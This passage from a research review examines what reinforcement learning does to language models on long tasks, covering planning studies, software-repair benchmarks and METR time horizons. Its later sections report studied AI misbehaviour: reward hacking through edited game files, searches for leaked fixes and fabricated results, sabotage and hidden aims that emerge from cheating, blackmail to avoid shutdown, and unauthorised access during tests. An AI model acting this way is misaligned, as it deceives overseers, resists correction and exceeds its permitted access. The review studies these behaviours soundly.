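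Lucky guesses cannot explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers in school mathematics. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and for 23 of the RL model's 25. They also found the base model catching up with the RL model in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

Another remedy is a measure called CoT-Pass@k, in which a language model judges the reasoning and only sound solutions count. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that this lowered scores by an average of 19.7 points for an older generation of models, but only 4.1 points for a newer one. Letting models write longer answers changed pass@64 by more than 50 points, so an apparent limit on a model's ability may partly be a limit on answer length.

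The distinction between strengthening and creating abilities is hardest to maintain for long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any error causes failure, and RL raises the success rate of each step from 90% to 99%. The base model could already do each step most of the time, but its chance of finishing the task was 0.003%, or about one in 38,000. After RL, the chance is 37%. Given 256 attempts ($k$ = 256), the base model would almost always fail every time, while the RL model would almost always succeed at least once.

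This could be one reason agents show a different pattern. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of times an agent could interact with its tools. The RL agent's lead over the base model grew with more attempts instead of disappearing. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that the RL model stayed ahead as attempts increased. However, few researchers can run hundreds of attempts on tasks that take hours, and an agent that makes an irreversible mistake may not get a second attempt.

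## What evidence shows better behaviour on long tasks?

RL makes models better at tasks with many steps, but the best-controlled experiments are small, and the most impressive results are the hardest to attribute to RL. In an artificial planning world, GRPO raised success by half in one setting and did little or nothing in others. On real software bugs, adding RL after SFT raised the success rate by four to six percentage points. The leading models now complete some tasks that take skilled people more than a day, but their developers changed many things besides RL.

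### A planning world with known training data

Men and colleagues generated their own training text and trained models on it from random parameters, so they knew everything the models had seen. The task resembles a crafting game. The model receives a list of materials, some of them useless, and has to combine the useful ones step by step into a target item. For example, a Star Elixir needs a Ruby Matrix and a Unicorn Matrix, the Ruby Matrix needs Nymph Gel and Quartz Solution, and so on down to the starting materials. The prompt doesn't contain the recipes, so the model has to learn them in training.

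The world has three versions: alchemy, farming and electronics. Short tasks take one to five steps, medium ones six to eight, and long ones nine or more, with a limit of 20. In each test, the model made eight attempts at 480 tasks of each length.

The researchers first varied the next-token training. Some models learned from demonstrations that contained only actions, and others from demonstrations with text before each action stating the goal, its recipe, the ingredients in stock and the ones still to make. The extra text raised success by 9 points on short tasks, 39 on medium-length ones and 46 on long ones. Models trained on actions alone learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower success rate.

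The length of the demonstrations mattered even more (average success in per cent):

| Demonstrations in training | Short tasks | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the short ones | 89.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| The same, plus 5% of the middle ones | 92.5 | 45.1 | 0.8 |
| All the short and middle ones | 98.0 | 87.7 | 1.7 |
| The same, plus half of the long ones | 98.2 | 88.1 | 74.8 |

A model trained only on short tasks could carry out single recipes but almost never chained six of them together. Adding 5% of the long demonstrations to the training data raised the share of long tasks solved at least once in eight attempts from 2.7% to 11.5%. Oddly, the model trained with this addition succeeded on only 41.6% of middle-length tasks, about half the rate without any long demonstrations, so individual figures in this study may be noisy.

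Success rates fell sharply when the demonstrations included poor ones, in which the model skips the planning and picks materials straight from its stock, often getting nothing. When all the demonstrations were good, models succeeded on 79.3% of tasks on average. The average fell to 26.1% when half were poor and to 15.2% when two-thirds were. With half poor, the success rate was 68% on short tasks but less than 1% on long ones. With two-thirds poor, all 3,840 attempts at long tasks failed.

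### Where GRPO worked and where it didn't

Men and colleagues then trained these three models further, using either GRPO or on-policy distillation. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for making the target item and 0 otherwise. In distillation, a teacher that solved every task scored the student's tokens. All the training tasks came from the alchemy world, while the tests covered all three. The table gives average success over short, middle and long tasks, in per cent:

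| Further training | All demonstrations good | Half poor | Two-thirds poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 26.1 | 15.2 |
| GRPO on short tasks | 79.4 | 36.2 | 22.6 |
| GRPO on middle tasks | 79.0 | 39.6 | 14.9 |
| GRPO on long tasks | 79.2 | 38.5 | 13.6 |
| Distillation on short tasks | 77.6 | 42.7 | 33.6 |
| Distillation on middle tasks | 77.9 | 41.4 | 34.1 |
| Distillation on long tasks | 78.2 | 41.3 | 33.8 |

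GRPO was unnecessary for the model trained only on good demonstrations, which already planned well every time. Its remaining errors came from recipes it had not learned properly. Each recipe is specific to one item, so rewarding the model for making one item does little to teach it the others. Men and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches such facts better.

GRPO was most effective when half the demonstrations were poor. The model then learned both planning and grabbing from the demonstrations, and because planning succeeded more often, the reward made planning more common. The same selection occurs in the parity example.

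GRPO couldn't help with medium-length or long tasks when two-thirds of the demonstrations were poor, because the model hardly ever succeeded at them and GRPO had almost nothing to learn from. The researchers compared the direction of the parameter changes early in training with their final direction. In the hardest settings, GRPO's curves on this comparison stayed at zero for the first checkpoints. Even when some attempts succeeded, GRPO's direction was less consistent on longer tasks, as expected from the credit assignment problem.

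Distillation worked on longer tasks than GRPO because it can learn before any attempt succeeds. Even at the first token of an attempt that will fail, the teacher can give planning a higher probability than grabbing. But the comparison favours distillation, since it assumes a teacher that already solves every long task, and GRPO was trained without one.

Distillation also made the student's attempts less varied. When half the demonstrations were poor, the distilled models had a higher average success rate than the models trained with GRPO, but they solved 46% to 48% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 53% to 55% for the GRPO models.

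The teacher also has to use the same recipes as the student. In one experiment, a second teacher was just as good but made the same items from different ingredients. On middle-length alchemy tasks, the student's success rate rose from 13.0% to 42.2% with the matching teacher and fell to 6.1% with the second. Real tasks can usually be done in several ways, so a model with a perfect score can still be a poor teacher.

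### From short tasks to longer ones

If practice on short tasks carried over to long ones, developers could avoid much of the cost of long attempts. The results of Men and colleagues suggest that it can, provided the model has already seen some long solutions. For the model with half its demonstrations poor, distillation on short alchemy tasks gave these results:

| Test tasks | Before (%) | After (%) | Increase |
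|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 68.1 | 81.5 | 1.2 times |
| Middle | 9.3 | 34.7 | 3.7 times |
| Long | 0.9 | 11.9 | 13 times |

The relative gain grows with task length, as expected when each step improves slightly. Training on long tasks instead of short ones did not give a better average. GRPO on short tasks also improved results on long ones, raising the share solved at least once in eight attempts from 6.0% to 18.3%.

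This is consistent with the earlier result that models trained only on short demonstrations fail at long tasks, because the models in the RL experiments had already seen long chains of recipes in pretraining. Further training mainly made them plan more often, which is useful at any length and in any of the three worlds. After distillation on middle-length alchemy tasks, success on middle-length farming tasks rose from 9.7% to 30.9%, although none of the further training involved farming.

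Zhang and colleagues found similar transfer with their artificial word problems. But in both studies, the long tasks were only modestly longer than the training tasks. Neither study shows that practice on tasks lasting minutes prepares an agent for tasks lasting days. Those involve things a short task may never require, such as remembering a decision made hundreds of steps earlier.

Recovering from mistakes is one sign of better behaviour on long tasks. Men and colleagues sorted attempts by whether they succeeded and whether they contained a wrong step, and found extremely few that succeeded despite a wrong step. The models had improved mainly by avoiding errors. The researchers recommend adding demonstrations that start from a mistake and show how to recover, because perfect demonstrations contain no mistakes to recover from.

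### Software repair before and after RL

Real software repair is a more convincing test of usefulness, although researchers have less control over what the model already knows. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports scores for the same models after SFT and again after RL. The test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in which the agent has to explore the code, edit it and pass hidden tests (scores in per cent):

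| Model | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| 32 billion parameters | 57.8 | 61.4 |

After RL, the smaller model fixed 29 more bugs and the larger one fixed 18 more. The larger model's gain could partly be chance, and it nearly disappears when the system makes eight attempts at each bug and chooses among them. In that setting, *SWE-Master* reports that the larger model fixed 70.2% of bugs after SFT and 70.8% after RL. This fits the view that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

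Demonstrations probably contributed far more than RL to the larger model's score. That model started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which solved between 6% and 14% of these bugs in three other teams' setups, according to *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). One of those teams raised its score from 14.3% to 40.2% with SFT alone. The setups differ, so these figures can't show exactly how much each stage contributed, but the jump from around 10% to 57.8% leaves little doubt that demonstrations contributed more.

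RL can account for more of the improvement when the demonstrations are weaker. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* describes a model that first trained on its own successful attempts, which taught it to use the tools correctly. More than 100 rounds of RL followed. The model's score levelled off during the first stage of RL, and after a second stage the finished model solved 39.0% of the bugs.

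GRPO brought a much larger gain, more than 18 points, in Jiang and colleagues' web-research experiment. The size of the benefit evidently depends on the task, the starting model and the RL method, so none of these numbers alone represents the effect of RL on agents in general.

### Think in Games

Tencent's *Think in Games* (Liao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to language models in *Honor of Kings*, a team battle game. Unlike AlphaStar, the model never played a match during training. Instead, it saw snapshots of recorded human games, one per minute, and chose from 40 team actions, such as attacking the top lane or defending the base. The reward was 1 if the choice matched what the human player did and 0 otherwise.

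For Qwen2.5-14B, the share of matching choices was:

| Training | Matching choices (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 53.2 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 70.1 |
| GRPO | 79.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 83.1 |

GRPO alone beat SFT alone, and SFT followed by GRPO scored highest. All four scores are exact multiples of 1/77, so the test may have had only 77 questions. If so, SFT followed by GRPO beat GRPO alone by three questions. The larger gaps are harder to attribute to chance. A newer model, Qwen3-14B, rose from 82.9% to 90.9% after SFT and 2,000 steps of GRPO, compared with 86.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so the training did little harm to other abilities.

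The experiment is still weak evidence about long tasks. AlphaStar was rewarded for winning, and each decision affected the rest of its game. In this experiment, each snapshot is a separate question, and the model is rewarded for imitating players, much as RPT rewards a model for predicting the true next token. Liao and colleagues used equal numbers of wins and losses, so the model got the same reward for copying a losing player as a winning one. The results show that reasoning trained with RL can improve single decisions in a complicated situation, but not that those decisions lead to better play over a whole game.

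### How METR measures long tasks

The best-known evidence of progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and has skilled people do them to find out how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation, which fits a curve for each model that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as

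$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the reward model. The time horizon $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

If $h$ is 8 hours and $\beta$ is 0.6, the model succeeds on 77% of two-hour tasks and 23% of 32-hour tasks. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 1.6 hours. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, not how long the agent runs, which may be much shorter.

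In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

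If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, as METR found in 2025, these models would complete tasks of roughly five to seven hours 80% of the time.

### How solid the numbers are

The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if it were as large as the differences between individual people. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could also affect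 the doubling time.

Long tasks are the hardest to measure because so few people have done them. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks.

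Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When time horizons double quickly, this can partly be because difficulty rises slowly over that range of task lengths.

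### How much of the trend is due to RL

RL can't explain the whole trend, which began in 2019, years before developers trained models at scale with verifiable rewards. It is a more plausible explanation for the recent acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) names RL as one reason AI progress sped up without a matching increase in research effort, but doesn't estimate how much RL contributed.

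Over the same period, developers also built larger models, trained them on more code and more records of agents at work, and gave agents better tools, longer contexts and ways to summarise their own history. Any of these changes could lengthen the tasks an agent can finish, and several also make RL work better, so their effects can't simply be added up. For example, an agent that forgets what it did an hour ago won't often succeed at a day-long task, so RL has few successes to reinforce.

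METR says the trend is also somewhat sensitive to which tasks are in the set. *How to game the METR plot* argues that developers train directly on the kinds of task that previously decided the score, mainly cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning problems. They have commercial reasons to do so, and need not be trying to improve their METR results. At the time, only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. The model does improve on those tasks, but the improvement may not extend far beyond them.

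A controlled test would measure one model's horizon before and after RL, with the same tools and memory. No developer appears to have published such a test for a leading model.

Differences between kinds of task do suggest that RL contributed to the progress. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR also set tasks that call for judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We would expect these results if much of the progress came from rewards that software can check. They don't prove it, because tasks that call for judgment may also be rarer in the demonstrations, and METR did find that models are improving on work that is hard to score.

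### Long benchmarks and real work

In July 2026, Men and colleagues concluded that models can make basic short plans but still struggle considerably with long ones. They based this on four 2026 benchmarks made specifically for long tasks, on which models still have plenty of room to improve: OSWorld 2.0 (which tests computer use), EdgeBench, Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench and DeepPlanning. Newer models may do better.

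OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a less tidy test, measuring how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. Task length alone is a poor guide to what an agent can do, since the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models.

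Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that METR's trend greatly overstates what agents can do in practice. By Naam's figures, the 80% horizon in September 2026 was about 12 minutes for OpenAI's agents and about 9 minutes for Google's. Naam compares these with a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure. But the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from a general index of AI capability, not a horizon that METR measured. Using the five to seven hours estimated above would reduce the ratio to about 25 to 35, still a very large gap.

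Some of that gap may come from the tasks themselves. If OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon must be around two hours or more, which is at least ten times their 80% horizon. METR's ratio is four to six. Impossible requests could produce the higher ratio, an objection Naam also discusses. If 15% of requests can't be completed, perhaps because necessary information is missing, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would then be very short even if it handled most long tasks well.

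## What failures does reward training bring?

Reward training can teach a model to score well without doing what its developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. Many coding models do it, especially on hard tasks, and in some experiments models that learned to cheat at programming went on to deceive and sabotage in other settings. Next-token training only partly prevents these failures, because human text also contains plenty of bad behaviour to copy.

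### From a boat race to software repair

In 2016, OpenAI used RL to train an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

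Language models also cheat at games when they can edit the game's files. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), three reasoning models played tic-tac-toe against an unbeatable opponent and could edit the files instead of making a move. OpenAI's o3-mini edited them 37.1% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 27.5% and OpenAI's o1 17.5%. The rate varied widely with the prompt. Under two of the six prompts, o1 never edited a file, but under one labelled "creative" it did so 63% of the time.

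In software repair, the usual shortcut is to look up the answer. Developers build many training tasks by copying a public code repository as it stood just before someone fixed a bug, and the copy's history sometimes still contains the fix. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models search for such leaks even when there are none. Gui removed the later history, blocked the network, and had eight models attempt 20 tasks three times each. The tasks came from the Linux kernel, FFmpeg (video software) and LLVM (tools for building compilers).

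Nearly every model searched anyway. Some tried to download the current code, some looked through the repository's raw storage for deleted versions, and some scanned the whole disk. Across eight models and nine of the FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, Gui recorded at least one such search in 35 of the 72 model-task pairs. This leaves out a tenth task that involved looking through installed packages. MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched on eight of the nine tasks and Kimi K2.7 Code on none. A ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not search on any of the 19 comparable tasks in the full set. Some of the counted searches, such as listing system folders, could be innocent. Gui believes the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers, but did not examine their training.

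Other evidence suggests that RL is at least partly responsible. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, and found that RL for reasoning substantially raised the rate of cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models that share the same pretraining. V3, whose later training relied mainly on SFT, cheated in 0.6% of trials, while R1-Zero, trained only with RL after pretraining, cheated in 13.9%. In one trial, R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, found that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

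This comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from RL, because R1-Zero also lacked the SFT that teaches a model to follow instructions. The exact rates also need some caution, because Thaman lists rates as low as 0.4% for groups of tasks whose stated sample sizes are so small that a single exploit would be more than 1%.

### Why a win at Go is harder to fake

AlphaZero could not access the program that scored its games, and its developers wanted it to win. The agent in the boat race could not access its scoring program either, but the points it earned were a poor substitute for winning. In the tic-tac-toe test, the goal was right, but the agent could access the files.

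Unit tests are often weak in two ways. If a function should sort any list of numbers but the tests try only five lists, a program that stores the five answers will pass. The agent may also be able to edit the tests or read the expected answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests can confirm that a patch passes, but not that the agent produced it through legitimate engineering.

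A learned judge has a further weakness, because RL finds the answers that it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model stood in for people, and smaller ones learned to imitate it. The researchers then trained language models on the smaller models' scores. The score from the large model roughly followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

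where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the small reward model. The true score rises at first, peaks when $\ln d = a/b-1$, and then falls, even while the small model's score keeps rising.

### Longer tasks leave more room

An honest solution to a longer task needs more correct steps, but a shortcut may take the same few steps however long the task is. Suppose an agent gets each honest step right 95% of the time and any error is fatal. Suppose also that in 0.5% of attempts it edits the tests instead, which always works:

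| Steps in the task | Chance that an honest attempt succeeds | Share of passing attempts that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0.59% | 46% |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 99% |

RL reinforces any attempt that passes, so on the 200-step task it would teach the model almost nothing but cheating. GRPO would also reinforce the cheating strongly. In a group of 16 attempts with one successful cheat and 15 honest failures, the cheat gets an advantage of +3.9.

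Thaman's results are consistent with this. The test set includes chains of up to seven tasks, each depending on the one before. Across 13 models, cheating was rare in chains of one or two tasks and rose sharply at five, then levelled off. The fifth task is the first marked on data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer check its own work. Making the honest solution harder, while leaving the shortcuts unchanged, raised o3's cheating rate from 11.8% to 19.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0% to 1.8% of trials.

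A long task also gives the agent time to find a shortcut. In the text games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models often needed several games to discover a cheat, but after using it once, they almost always used it again.

Large programs are also harder to test thoroughly. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that used those features together. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues treat the difference as reward hacking, though some of it is probably due to ordinary bugs.

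Better environments prevent much of the cheating. Thaman restricted access to files, checked each step and protected the scoring program. This cut the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the rate of successful solutions barely changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). However, Gui's models kept searching in an environment with nothing to find, so blocking a shortcut doesn't remove a habit the model already has.

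Reading the model's reasoning can also help, since 72% of the exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient. But reading the reasoning may become less useful, as Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

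### When cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat in training may also learn other misaligned behavior. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They took a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or through next-token training on synthetic documents. One trick was to end the program early with a code that signals success. They then trained the model with RL on coding environments from Anthropic's own training, chosen because these tricks worked there.

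As the model learned to cheat, its scores on tests of other misbehaviour got worse. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding its real aims. When it worked as a coding agent on the research project itself, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect. Its training had not rewarded deception or sabotage of this kind. One explanation is that pretraining links cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding cheating strengthens a character that also misbehaves in other ways.

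The researchers tested several remedies:

- Preventing the model from cheating during training also prevented the wider misbehaviour.
- Ordinary RLHF on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent. More varied safety training worked better.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during RL that cheating is acceptable in this task. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

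Inoculation prompting probably works because the model no longer has to act against its instructions to earn the reward, so training strengthens "do this when it is allowed" instead of "break the rules". But a separate 2025 study on Anthropic's alignment blog found that more passes through the training data sometimes weakened the effect, and that it can be hard to choose a good prompt in advance.

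The experiment shows that this can happen in realistic training, but not how often it does, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose vulnerable environments. Other researchers have since replicated the main result in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), using four or five RL runs per setting. Cheating again led to wider misbehaviour, and both inoculation prompting and secure environments reduced it. Training on synthetic documents, which was meant to have the same effect as inoculation prompting, did not work, although tests suggested that the model had absorbed the documents' message.

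### Can imitation hold the model back?

A KL penalty keeps the model close to its behaviour before RL, and so, indirectly, to human text. But it can't tell cheating from honest success. Suppose that before RL a model solves a task honestly in 1% of attempts and cheats in 0.1%, and that both earn a reward of 1. The formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives:

| Outcome | Before RL | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
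|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 1.0% | 6.9% | 90.5% |
| Cheating | 0.1% | 0.7% | 9.1% |
| Failure | 98.9% | 92.4% | 0.4% |

Cheating stays a tenth as common as honest success at either setting. The penalty gives some protection, because without it cheating could take over completely. But a penalty strong enough to keep cheating below 1% also keeps the model from learning the task. Song and colleagues similarly found that their strongest penalty hurt performance in mathematics. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

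An anchor to an earlier model is also only as good as that model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that earlier studies of large-scale RL leave open whether cheating comes purely from RL or is already latent after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Developers can try to improve the anchor itself. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) was an early attempt. Its most successful method used automatic scorers to rate passages for problems such as offensive language, and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one. The model then trained on all of the text with the next-token loss. In use, it was given the "good" marker and generated text to match. This reduced unwanted text by up to a factor of ten, and worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by correction. The models were small, and the experiments tested the text they wrote rather than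 their actions as agents.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure that seems to have come from pretraining. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of conversations without tools. The researchers concluded that in these unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from human text, including science fiction, about how AIs behave. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

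They then trained Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three fictional dilemmas:

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
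| The AI advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice examples differ greatly from the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks. Yet they worked as well as a set 28 times larger, and the resulting model did better on a separate audit. The quality of the examples was essential, since misbehaviour was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why). In another experiment, next-token training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

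In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later RL. But that RL rewarded harmless behaviour, so it didn't test whether the benefits would last if RL rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

In December 2026, Lindsey, writing about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, warned that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' results fit this warning when they trained on plain demonstrations of resisting temptation, but not when they trained on examples of giving advice.

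### Do long-horizon rewards make models pursue goals?

Training a model with reinforcement learning (RL) on many long tasks could teach it to seek access, money and freedom from interruption in general, because these are useful in almost any such task. RL gives an action credit for what follows it. If finding a password at step 10 makes success at step 500 more likely, training makes the agent more likely to look for passwords, even if no human demonstration includes that. Next-token training never favours a prediction for its consequences, because it compares each prediction with an existing text that the prediction can't change.

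Some recent incidents fit this argument. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real computers during tests, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as one of the causes. But neither incident included a comparable model trained only by imitation, so they can't show that long-horizon rewards were responsible.

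The main objection is that imitation teaches goal pursuit too. People pursue goals in much of what they write, so a model has to represent those goals to predict their text well. The blackmail that Kutasov and colleagues studied looks like determined goal pursuit, yet they traced it mainly to pretraining. A reward also doesn't necessarily give a model one overriding aim, because it strengthens whatever came before success, which may be a loose set of habits. Chen and colleagues' reasoning models wrote down deeper look-ahead but made little use of it, which is not how a committed long-term planner would behave.

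RL doesn't always lead to more cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that reward hacking fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed almost none in Gui's tests. But Thaman's harder tasks brought out some cheating in Claude models that had shown none before, so low rates on ordinary tasks may be misleading. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub likewise considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

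Inoculation prompting complicates both positions. MacDiarmid and colleagues rewarded the same cheating with and without the prompt, but the wider misbehaviour was far less common when the prompt was used. What the model learned therefore depended on both the reward and how the model understood the situation, and much of that understanding came from text.

REINFORCE with a pass-or-fail reward amounts to next-token training on the model's own successes, so the choice between the two objectives may not determine whether a model learns to pursue goals. If selecting attempts by their results teaches a model to pursue goals, SFT on selected attempts should too, and developers now use such data widely. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train some copies of one base model on the outcomes of long tasks and others on human demonstrations until they were equally capable, then compare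 them in unfamiliar situations.
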